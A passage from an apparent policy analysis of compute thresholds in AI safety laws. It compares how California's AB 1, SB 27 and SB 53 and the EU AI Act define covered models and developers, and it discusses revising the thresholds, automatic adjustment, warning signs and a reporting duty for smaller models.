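| Open-weight start-up | Covered | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** |
| Application firm | Left out | Left out | **Needlessly covered** | Left out |
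| Cloud host | Left out | Left out | **Needlessly covered** | Left out |

A compute threshold of 10^25 operations classifies all five companies correctly on its own, but the choice of companies makes it look more accurate than it is. It would needlessly cover a sixth company that trained a weak video model with 2 × 10^25 operations, and it would miss a seventh that distilled the efficient laboratory's model with 8 × 10^24. The rule is also hard on the start-up, because an outside audit costing $5 million a year would take an eighth of its revenue, compared with less than a thousandth of the closed laboratory's. Lawmakers could reduce that burden by paying for the start-up's audit or requiring a simpler one, without exempting its model from testing.

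The three state laws use the second rule for their heavier duties. It misses the efficient laboratory, which earns six times the required revenue, because good methods kept its compute below 10^26. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring the laboratory in, but the start-up would still fall outside the rule because its revenue is too low.

Replacing "and" with "or" makes the rule much broader but not much better. The rule would cover the efficient laboratory, but only because of its high revenue. A competitor with the same model and $400 million in revenue would not be covered. The rule would also cover the application firm and the cloud host, which would have to write safety plans for training runs they do not carry out. Both earn money from the start-up's model, but the rule would not cover the start-up, the only one of the three that could have tested the model before publishing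 it.

If lawmakers want rules for the host and the application firm, those rules should depend on how many people a service reaches or what its agents are allowed to do.

SB 27's definition covers both laboratories and leaves out the two companies that do no frontier research. However, its coverage of the efficient laboratory depends on how that laboratory divides its spending. If $1.3 billion of its $2 billion went on experiments with models below 10^25 FLOP, only $700 million would count, and the bill would not cover the laboratory.

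The definition also misses the start-up, which may be right for SB 27. The bill is meant to slow the companies most able to automate their own research, and a start-up that spends $300 million a year is probably not one of them. The case for covering the start-up is stronger in a law on testing before release, because it publishes its weights. A legislature that wants both kinds of duty should therefore write two triggers. Duties to test models and protect their weights can depend on the model, and limits on research can depend on the company.

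### Who can change the line

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to consider every year whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" are still suitable. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California lists another every January after that, with no end date.

Under the statute, the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It should also prefer definitions that let developers know early whether the law covers them, that are simple to apply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria. If Congress passed a federal threshold of 10^26, the department would have to align with it as far as the purposes of California's law allow, which would favor a higher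 threshold than AB 1's 10^25.

The review is also supposed to keep the law focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Anthropic's figures for its Claude models suggest that a developer can advance the frontier with less than 10^26 operations, which is now a reason to lower the threshold, although an official could also read the phrase as a reason to raise it as the largest training runs grow. The department may not have this evidence in its public comments, because it said it would review only those it received before 1 June, six months before Anthropic's disclosure.

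Under the current law, the department can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass a bill to make it. MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* notes that earlier versions of SB 53 would have let the department make its own rules on the law's scope. In 2024 the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed a similar power for SB 1047, which would have let a state office update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

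That delay affects where the legislature should set the threshold. Suppose the department finds in January 2027 that a worrying capability takes 10^25 operations. The legislature passes a bill that year, and the new threshold takes effect in January 2028. If the compute needed falls to a third each year, the capability then takes 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and by January 2029, when another revision could take effect, it takes 1.1 × 10^24. For the threshold to work throughout 2028, the legislature would have to set it at about a ninth of what the department measured.

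The EU has a faster procedure. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under powers the original law gives it. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect without a new statute. The Commission can use the same procedure to update the criteria in Annex XIII.

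Because the Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, the Commission could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. It should therefore explain which models it wants to cover before it changes the number.

SB 27 would allow even faster changes, but to the duties instead of the trigger. The Office of Emergency Services would review the research cap and the waiting period every quarter, according to Focal News. The bill's definition of a frontier model exempts models below 10^25, so a quarterly change to the cap would not affect research that companies had moved to smaller models.

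### Automatic adjustment

A legislature could write the change into the law in advance, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. Developers could then plan for it. But lawmakers have no reliable rate to use, and an error compounds every year. If the law assumed that the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, and it actually fell twofold, the threshold would be about five times too low after four years.

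A safer design would use a cautious default and let a regulator correct it. For example, the threshold could halve every January unless the regulator published evidence for a different figure. Starting from 10^26, it would reach 1.25 × 10^25 after three years. The threshold would keep falling if officials and legislators did nothing, whereas under California's present system it stays the same.

The regulator could base its corrections on a private set of tests, choosing a score that represents the capability lawmakers are worried about. Each year it would look for the smallest training run that had reached that score. If the smallest run used 10^26 operations when the law passed and 2 × 10^25 two years later, the compute needed has fallen about 2.2-fold a year, and the regulator could lower the threshold to 2 × 10^25. It would need compute totals from developers below the existing threshold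 as well as above it.

A lower threshold should normally apply only to models trained after the change. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024. If a state lowered its threshold to 10^25 in 2027 and applied it to every model still in use, the law would start to cover Llama, even though Llama had not become more capable and much better models had since appeared.

Financial conditions need updating too. Adjusting them for inflation would be simple, but companies just below a research-spending threshold could still do more with the same money each year.

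### Signs that a threshold needs changing

A regulator should not wait for the annual report if the evidence changes sooner. Most warning signs have more than one possible explanation, so the regulator should check the cause of each before anyone changes the threshold.

| Sign | What it may mean | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| A developer says that a leading model used less compute than the threshold | The threshold is too high | What the developer counted, and how the model compares with covered ones |
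| Pretraining loss starts to fall much faster | Methods have improved, or training runs have grown | Compute totals for equally capable models from different years |
| An open-weight model below the threshold matches covered models on private tests | The threshold is too high, and anyone can already download the ability | Which dangerous abilities the model has, and whether it was distilled |
| An uncovered model causes a serious incident | The threshold is too high, or the law defines incidents too narrowly | The model's training compute |
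| Evaluations of covered models rarely find anything worrying | The threshold is too low, or the tests are too weak | Whether the tests find problems in the strongest models |
| Developers create many models just below the threshold | Companies are avoiding the duties | Whether those models have a common origin or were later merged |

The second sign has already appeared at OpenAI. This justifies asking the company for compute totals, but not lowering a threshold by the same factor, because the company's scores on capability tests did not improve correspondingly faster.

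Officials can quickly see when the threshold covers too many weak models, because they receive reports about the models above it. But they usually learn about capable models below it only if a company volunteers the information, as Anthropic did, or something goes wrong, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

A light reporting duty at a lower level of compute would reduce this imbalance. The EU already has a partial version, since developers of general-purpose models must record their training compute and give it to the AI Office on request. The three American state laws require nothing comparable below 10^26 operations. A state could require a one-page notice for any model trained with at least 10^24 operations, listing the compute total, any original or teacher model, and the planned release date. The open-weight start-up in the example would have to file one, and the state could test its model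 before the weights were public.
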